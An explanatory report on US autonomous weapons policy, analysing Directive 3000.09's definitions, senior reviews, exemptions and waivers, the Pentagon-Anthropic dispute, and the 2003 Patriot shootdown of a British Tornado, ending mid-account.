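# Autonomous weapons policy in the United States: the existing rules and the dispute over whether they are adequate

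## Which rules govern a weapon in the United States

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack a target without further human input. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades. No US statute or treaty in force bans them, a point Army Recognition attributes to the Congressional Research Service. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using them, contrary to what the press often reports.

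The rules that govern a weapon in the United States vary greatly in strength. The strongest is the law of war, meaning the treaties and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict. The most often cited, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", ranks much lower. It is a policy that the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. Until early 2026, only specialists argued about whether these rules are good enough for weapons that use artificial intelligence. That changed when the AI company Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use the company's models for any lawful purpose.

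### In, on and out of the loop

Under the directive, a weapon is an "autonomous weapon system" if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" (engaging means attacking) without further input from its operator. Because this definition depends on the operator's role much more than on the machine's sophistication, a fairly crude device can meet it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous.

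A far more advanced drone can fall into the other category. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Without that operating rule, the same aircraft would be classified differently.

Academics, journalists and many officials use a different vocabulary, built on the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack and firing:

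- **Human in the loop:** the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive's nearest term is "semi-autonomous weapon system".
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive's term is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system".
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks, and nobody needs to supervise it.

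The loop phrases match the directive's categories only roughly. The directive does not use them, and it classifies a weapon with a human on the loop as a kind of autonomous weapon, while casual usage often treats it as a milder alternative. Having a human "in the loop" can also mean less human control than the phrase suggests, since a "fire and forget" missile that homes in on its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person chose the target.

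In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The Pentagon could therefore abandon the practice the official described without violating the directive, as long as each new weapon passed any required reviews.

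### Frontier models and older targeting software

The software in a weapon like the Harpy only compares what a sensor picks up with a stored pattern, such as the signal of an enemy radar, and reports whether the two match. The image-recognition programs in newer drones learn from pictures instead of following a fixed template, but they still have a narrow task, such as finding a tank in the video and tracking it.

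A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of text, images and computer code without a single task in mind, and the user then tells it what to do in ordinary language. The same model can summarise an intercepted message, write a program, or make a plan and carry it out step by step using other software. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded those four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of its model, Claude.

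The term "frontier model" has no settled legal definition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, requires agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff, but does not include the term among its eleven definitions. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not mention such models.

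The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A model that runs in a headquarters and proposes targets to an officer is a decision-support system and, on an ordinary reading, not a weapon system. As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon. The directive therefore does not cover most known military uses of frontier models, even though people invoke it when they argue about those uses.

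### The layers of rule, from strongest to weakest

**Treaties and the customary law of war.** The President makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Customary law develops from what states do over time in the belief that the law requires it. No government can change either alone, although it can withdraw from many treaties. These rules bind the United States as a whole, so in an armed conflict they apply to CIA officers as well as soldiers. They impose general duties, such as directing attacks at military targets and not at civilians, that apply to every type of weapon. Courts-martial can try service members who break the rules, and the War Crimes Act of 1996 makes the most serious breaches a federal crime. In both cases American authorities decide whether to prosecute, and the United States has never joined the International Criminal Court.

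American courts give treaties and federal statutes equal rank. If the two conflict, courts apply the later one, but the United States is still bound by its promises to its treaty partners. A new treaty on autonomous weapons seems far off. Countries have discussed one since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, but decisions there require consensus, and the United States does not support a ban.

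**Statutes.** Congress passes them and only Congress can repeal them. They bind the whole executive branch, which makes them the one purely domestic layer that a President or a Secretary of Defense cannot undo by signature. On autonomous weapons Congress has so far used this power mainly to ask for information. Through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, it has required the Secretary of Defense to report three things:

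- any change to the directive, within 30 days;
- the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, every year through 2029;
- any waiver issued under the directive.

None of these duties blocks a weapon, and if the department reports late or gives little detail, the usual remedy is political: Congress can hold a hearing or withhold money. A bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would go further by writing the directive's review process into statute (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

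**Presidential orders.** The President issues these alone, and the same President or the next can cancel them with a single line of text. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, cancelled the national security memorandum before it in this way. Such orders bind the agencies under the President, and NSPM-11 is addressed to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, among others. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so an official who ignores it answers only to the President.

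The order gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version was publicly known by early December, though an unpublished one could exist.

**Pentagon directives.** Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 text. The department can rewrite or cancel a directive without anyone's permission, and in this case it only has to give Congress the notice described above. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it was issued then because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also said that the text "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

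The directive imposes procedural requirements, mainly that three senior officials review certain autonomous weapons. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no penalty for violations. Someone who ignored it might face military discipline or lose their post, but the department itself would decide that.

The Secretary or another senior official can sign a Pentagon memorandum in a day, but memoranda carry modest weight within the department. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said a 2021 memo on responsible AI was "not a department instruction", though the department had signalled that staff should follow it.

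A memo can still change a good deal, but some changes need the President or Congress. In a memo dated 30 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a plan for a new military command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the memo alone could empower an existing office to coordinate investment in autonomy. Creating the command requires the President, who must then notify Congress within 60 days. Its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation.

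Memoranda can also change how a stronger rule works in practice without changing its wording. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon press release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, announced a memo under which lawyers must generally finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. As the release says, the memo authorises no violation of law, and lawyers must still review the weapon, but they have less time to do it. Memos are also not very stable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued the corrected copy in November 2026, soon after unveiling the original.

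A contract binds the company and the department that sign it, and they can amend it whenever both agree. The ordinary remedy for a breach is to end the contract or claim damages. Under new Pentagon guidance on politically "unbiased" AI, for example, a vendor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, and the department may take action under the contract if the vendor fails to correct a violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

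Companies have also tried to use contracts to limit what the military does with their models. Such a limit lasts only as long as the military wants that supplier. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and moved to stop using its products. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on.

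### Whom the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies only to organisations within the department. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School pointed out that the directive therefore does not bind law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations abroad. If one of those agencies acquired a weapon that selects its own targets, the directive would not require the three senior officials to approve it.

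The law of war still binds the CIA in an armed conflict, and the Constitution still limits the force police may use. NSPM-11 also covers national security agencies outside the Pentagon, but its public text requires only the Pentagon to maintain a policy on autonomy in weapons. It also calls for a classified annex, which outsiders cannot assess.

### Three questions inside the word "adequate"

People who disagree about whether the rules are adequate are often answering different questions.

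The law of war nearly always applies, since it governs attacks whatever the weapon. Whether the Pentagon's directive applies depends on the system. It covers a drone that hunts radars, for example. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that sift incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

The second question is whether the people a rule restrains can change or waive it. The Pentagon cannot repeal a statute, but it can rewrite its own directive and waive the directive's main check. NSPM-11 leaves this arrangement in place. Introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations said the order places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with external regulators.

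The public has little information with which to check whether officials follow the rules. In its review of the directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a finding by congressional researchers that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Outsiders cannot tell whether no weapon had needed the review or some had passed it in secret. Congress has since required annual reports, but these go to its defence committees.

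Someone can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the other two. In much of the public dispute, one camp defends the first answer while the other attacks the second and third.

The Pentagon and the White House broadly consider the existing rules adequate. The Pentagon maintains that its commanders remain in charge of every decision and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The White House bases its trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Just Security takes a similar position, calling for clearer definitions in the directive but no overhaul.

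Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic call the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons and want a new treaty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers today's frontier models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and insisted on a contractual limit in addition to the law. In *Expert Comment*, a March 2026 University of Oxford commentary, Brianna Rosen objects that the directive is internal policy, not statute, and that contracts with AI companies cannot replace public rules.

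## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons: definitions, approvals and exemptions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons into classes in its glossary. A few paragraphs require senior officials to approve weapons in some of those classes and exempt the others. The longest section of the 24-page directive assigns duties to particular offices. The White House has ordered an update and a yearly review, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

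### How the glossary sorts weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. An operator-supervised system must be designed to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

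A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so if an AI agent chose a missile's target and nobody confirmed the choice, the agent and the missile together would seem to be an autonomous weapon under this wording.

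The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what the military intends them to do, so the same machine can fit both definitions. To deal with this overlap, the directive counts a weapon as purely semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. Many existing weapons have several modes. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, gives the examples of Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system.

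Many borderline cases depend on the meaning of "specific target group". The 2012 directive used the phrase without defining it. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The definition excludes a general class of targets or a type of target, such as one model of tank.

An operator who sees four tanks beside a bridge and sends a drone with tank-recognition software to attack them has selected a specific target group, so the drone can choose among the four without counting as autonomous. If she sends the same drone up the valley to attack any tank of that model, she has named only a type of target, and the drone selects which tanks to attack. A drone that the military intends for the second use needs senior review, but an identical drone intended only for the first does not. Paul Scharre led the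 Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new text.

The definition does not limit the size of a group, how far it may move after the operator sees it, or how old the operator's information may be. An order to destroy every vehicle in one depot arguably specifies a discrete group, even if the operator has not seen each vehicle.

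### Two rounds of approval

An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. All three must approve each time. For development, they are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

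Formal development begins fairly late. In a major programme it starts at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the product, and in smaller programmes it starts after the preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build and test early versions of an autonomous weapon before any of these officials has to look at it.

A military service that wants approval sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which has only an advisory role, then supports the three officials. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. A service can ask the group beforehand whether a weapon needs the review.

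In the first round the officials mostly check designs and plans, and in the second they mostly check results:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it, and that operators can follow the law of war |
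| Time and place | The weapon finishes its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intend, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate point |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate point |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the likelihood and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
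| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate point | Operators have adequate training, understandable controls and clear steps for switching functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | The use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with those principles |
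| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Some of these requirements are looser than they first appear. The glossary defines "minimising" failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

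Scharre also concludes that the limits on time and place bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in either. This is a real constraint, but the limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, and they could intend a long mission over a large area.

### The exemptions

Some things fall outside the directive altogether: cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The directive does cover the weapons in paragraph 1.2.d, but they can skip the senior review:

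1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that provide local defence for a base with people in it, or for a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle. They may select only "materiel" targets, and the attack they defend against must be a "time-critical or saturation" one, meaning that it leaves very little time to respond or involves too many incoming weapons at once.
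3. Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. Jamming a drone's radio link would be an example.

"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, and it includes aircraft even when they have crews inside. Scharre names aircraft and vehicles among the objects that a supervised weapon may attack under these exemptions. The exemptions therefore exclude weapons that select people as targets, but they can include weapons that kill people by destroying the aircraft or vehicles they are in.

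An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review. Under the 2023 text, Pentagon acquisition rules must also require a written record of why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. According to Scharre, the old process never required anyone to check whether a weapon needed senior review, so a weapon could have gone through the whole acquisition system without the question coming up.

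The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so commanders could in principle get around its limits by using the weapon differently once they have it. The directive forbids this, and a commander who wants to use a supervised defensive weapon to search for targets must first get specific approval.

### Modified weapons, waivers and the meaning of "fielding"

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new senior reviews, one before formal development and another before fielding, if it differs "substantially" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures. The same reviews are required when engineers add autonomy to an older weapon that never had it, unless the result fits an exemption.

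Any one of the officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them for urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process entirely, which is accurate for the senior reviews, since a weapon with a waiver could reach troops without the three officials' approval. The weapon would still have to be tested and examined by lawyers, because those requirements are in parts of the directive that the waiver does not cover.

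"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A service can therefore fly a swarm of autonomous drones in an exercise without the second approval, and without the first if the drones have not yet reached formal development. This makes sense, since a service has to try a weapon out before it can show officials how it performs. It also means a unit can get used to a weapon, and a manufacturer can build many of them, before the second review.

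Under the same definition, a weapon counts as fielded if it goes into operational use through any acquisition method, including a prototyping project. A military service therefore cannot avoid the review by describing the wartime use of a prototype as an experiment.

### Four weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a one-page flow chart of yes-or-no questions. If a weapon qualifies for any exemption or is covered by an earlier approval, it proceeds under ordinary acquisition rules. If every answer is no, it goes to senior review.

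The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. The gun then selects and engages targets itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon, and an operator-supervised one if the operator can also stop it. It needs no senior review because it qualifies for the exemption for defending crewed platforms: it fires at missiles, which are materiel, to protect a crewed ship from an attack that leaves very little time to respond. It would need review if the Navy reprogrammed it to target individual people.

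The directive classes a "fire and forget" homing missile as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using it maximise the probability that its seeker (the sensor in its nose) will find only targets an operator has selected. For example, a fighter pilot may fire such a missile at one enemy aircraft. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker and steers towards what the seeker detects. The seeker cannot identify the aircraft the pilot chose, so the pilot has to pick a position and moment to fire when only that aircraft is likely to be in the seeker's view. The missile needs no senior review unless it also has a mode in which the pilot can fire it into an area to find any aircraft there.

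The directive classifies weapons mainly by who picks the target, and much less by what anyone can do afterwards, so its labels can mislead. The Phalanx gun is "autonomous" even though a sailor can switch it off in the middle of an engagement. A missile that a pilot may be unable to call back is "semi-autonomous". Horowitz gives the example of a missile that homes in on enemy radars. Nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar could be on the roof of a school or a hospital.

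A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One that looks for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a tank model is a type of target, not a specific target group. It needs both rounds of approval because it attacks with explosives and isn't used for defence, so no exemption applies. This would be true even if an operator watched its video and could call off each attack, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The officials would have to be satisfied that its design accounts for the risk to non-targets, so recognising the tank model would not be enough in a war where both sides use it.

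The result changes if a person picks the tank. The Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine that completes an attack by itself after a human selects the target. A US weapon that worked only in this way would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

The last and hardest case is one in which officials have approved the tank-hunting munition and its manufacturer then replaces the targeting software with a new AI model. Changes to algorithms can trigger a new review. If the old software matched shapes against stored templates and the new model learned from thousands of images, the change is surely substantial and the munition needs a new review in both rounds. If the manufacturer only retrained the same model on some extra images, the munition probably doesn't need one. Much also depends on how broadly the officials worded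 their first approval.

The directive gives no test for what counts as "substantially" different, and it does not name the official who decides. A service can ask the working group but does not have to. The directive requires a written record for the exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d, but not for a decision that a modified weapon is still covered by its old approval. It also requires weapons to be quick to reprogram, yet a large enough change to a weapon's algorithms means it must go back to three senior Pentagon officials for approval. The treatment of modified weapons is probably the weakest part of the directive for weapons that run on AI, because their makers may update the software every few weeks.

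### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The old directive confused people both inside and outside the Pentagon. Before the rewrite, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, although many believed otherwise. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to imagine the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people who worked there thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, some of the department's leaders treated the directive's review as a bureaucratic barrier to building such weapons.

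That belief may have led programme managers to avoid designs that would have needed the review, which would help explain why no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. It may also be that every weapon built in those years fitted an exemption. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review, which is compatible with both explanations.

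When the new version came out, Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". He was right on the main points. The definition of an autonomous weapon is the same except that "operator" replaces "human operator", and the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the basic structure of the review are unchanged. Much of the added text explains how to carry out the review, including a new working group, a flow chart and an address for requests.

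Several changes made the rules stricter. The old text limited how long an autonomous weapon could operate, and the new one also limits where it can operate. The new text adds a rule on modified weapons and a requirement that the design account for risks to non-targets. The testing rules now apply regardless of how a service acquires the weapon.

Other changes in 2023 loosened the exemptions. Under the 2012 version, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it was in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a base can rely on a networked weapon some distance away. The 2023 version also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. He also notes that this exemption lacks the condition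 about time-critical or saturation attacks, but does not explain why. Read literally, the exemption would allow a supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship to fire at slower and less urgent threats without senior review, although the same weapon on a crewed ship would need that review.

The rule on who may request a waiver also changed. The 2012 text listed two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon later split one of those under secretary posts in two, and the 2023 text lists three under secretaries "or" the Vice Chairman. Scharre points out that, in theory, any one of them can now request a waiver without the agreement of the others.

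### The duties added for AI

The 2023 directive requires any AI in a weapon to follow five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. When the original directive was issued in 2012, the Pentagon had no general policy on AI. Under the principles, AI must be responsible (people remain answerable for it), equitable (the department takes steps against unintended bias), traceable (staff understand how it works), reliable (it has "explicit, well-defined uses" and passes tests for those uses) and governable (people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways).

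A separate design rule requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to the relevant staff, who must also be able to audit and explain them. Scharre links this rule to the spread of deep learning after 2012. Deep learning systems learn from examples, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular answer. The directive also assigns the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, a post created in 2022, to monitor AI in weapons and issue guidance on testing it.

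These duties apply to exempt weapons as well as to those that need senior review. Their weakness is that they are so general. A programme has to be "consistent with" the principles, but the directive does not specify how much explanation is enough for a targeting model with millions of parameters. The requirement of well-defined uses is the one most likely to be a problem for a frontier model, because its makers do not train it for a single task. To put one in a weapon, a programme would have to define a narrow use and test the model for it.

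### What the critics object to

Human Rights Watch welcomes the new geographic limits, but its most basic objection is that the directive forbids nothing. The Pentagon may develop a weapon that selects people as targets if the officials approve, and in an urgent case it may do so without their approval. The organisation accepts that an exemption for defence against incoming weapons may be legitimate. It wants the United States to prohibit weapons that target people, limit the use of waivers and publish how the reviews work. It also asks who decides when a weapon needs a review. The directive leaves the same question open when a manufacturer replaces the software in an approved weapon.

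Human Rights Watch also objects to changes in the directive's wording. It argues that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers only force used against the wrong target, so a weapon could hit the right target, damage civilian infrastructure nearby and still not count as having failed. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The full text partly supports the official, because it also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", words that Human Rights Watch leaves out of its quotation.

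The objection to the phrase "sufficient confidence" is stronger. The testing rules in the 2012 directive were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre, who is far more sympathetic to the directive, agrees that this is a softer requirement. The new wording may just be more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle, but it lets the Pentagon decide how much confidence is sufficient.

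Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, written for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, counts six uses of the phrase in the new text and none in the old. He reads this as a message to weapons designers that approval will follow if they work through the directive's requirements one by one. That overstates what the text promises, because the three officials can refuse a weapon, and the flow chart includes that result ("Do not develop or field the system"). Human Rights Watch also gives the count of six but credits it to an email from Klare, so the criticism has fewer independent sources than it seems.

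Klare's broader point holds up better. He told Breaking Defense that the rewrite was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who now know what criteria they have to meet. A review is easier to pass when people understand it, and supporters of the directive would hardly deny this. If some leaders had mistaken the old review for a barrier, correcting that mistake was bound to encourage the development of autonomous weapons. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of the weapons and on whether the three officials ever reject one, which the public cannot know.

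### Update the definitions or replace them?

By 2026 the argument had moved on to the definitions. In his July article in Just Security, Noah Tan called for an update rather than an overhaul, arguing that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed a gap because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The four cases above mostly support his call for an update. The glossary's definitions are fairly easy to apply to the gun, the missile and the tank-hunting munition. They are harder to apply to software that changes after approval. Defining a "substantial" change could solve some of that problem, much as defining "specific target group" solved an earlier one.

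In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. The same phrase can bring to mind a cruise missile that works without GPS or a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They think this year's break between the Pentagon and Anthropic came partly from the two sides using different terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon used the directive's term, which also covers a ship's gun from the 1980s.

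This is a convincing description of weapons, but it is less useful for deciding which ones need senior review, because a programme manager needs a yes-or-no answer. The directive already allows for differences of degree by exempting some autonomous weapons based on what they attack and what they defend. A finer scale would still need a cut-off for the review, and the Pentagon would choose it as long as the rule remains a Pentagon directive.

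## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The directive requires weapons of every class to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service takes it to mean that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. That person must also determine that the use will be careful and will comply with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire). On this reading, nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each attack.

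Suppose an officer knows that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships. She could send an autonomous missile to search the area for an hour, and it could sink a ship she never saw. On this reading, she exercised her judgment before the launch. The phrase doesn't specify how much she has to know about the area or how recent her information has to be.

### "Judgment" and "control"

The phrase dates from the 2012 directive. In *A human touch*, a study of how the Pentagon came to adopt the standard, Saxon (2016) explains that the drafters based their definition of an autonomous weapon on selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to focus on lethal force, where human judgment and the law of war both apply. Saxon argued that the standard would become "ineffective and irrelevant" as weapons get faster and armed forces compete for the advantage of speed.

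The United States explained "appropriate levels of human judgment" in an August 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. American officials argued that the right level depends on context and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. They considered it most important that machines do what commanders and operators intend.

Many campaigners and some governments prefer "meaningful human control". That phrase has no agreed definition either, but "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what a weapon does after launch, whereas a commander can finish exercising judgment before then. "Meaningful" also raises the question of how good that control is, since a person who presses a button without the time or information to refuse has control only in name.

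Military writers often find this too restrictive. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that it assumes fairly simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. Western armies mostly claim that their commanders set out the purpose and the acceptable risk, then let subordinates work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend that model to machines, though they concede that several of its principles apply to machines only in part. Trust is one difficulty, because a commander trusts a lieutenant partly from having seen him cope with things nobody planned for, and automated weapons have tended to fail in those situations.

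The UN expert group has since moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the terms the two sides prefer. The phrase doesn't specify how much judgement or control a weapon's crew needs, and looking at a case helps answer that question.

### How a Patriot battery worked in 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where a small crew watches the radar picture. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

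John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude almost anything on the radar was a threat, and a mistake by the computer would have mattered less because a nuclear war would already have been under way. Patriot works lower down, in air that friendly aircraft also use. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off.

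That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to the automatic mode. The Army was delighted with the results. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that crews would come to rely on it too much, but he says the paper had no effect. The Army later shortened training and put less experienced people in the vans.

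When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally tasked with fighting aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. They could, however, fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

The most detailed public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado bomber with two men aboard was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It was following the published procedures for height and speed, and the pilot had just begun to descend.

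A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types in use worldwide, not on the ones Iraq had. The descending Tornado met those criteria, so the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

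The system then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not respond. The inquiry concluded that the plane's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes that might have identified the plane, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

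The crew could not easily consult anyone else because their communications gear was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working by itself, not that the weapon fired by itself. The crew launched the missile, and both airmen died.

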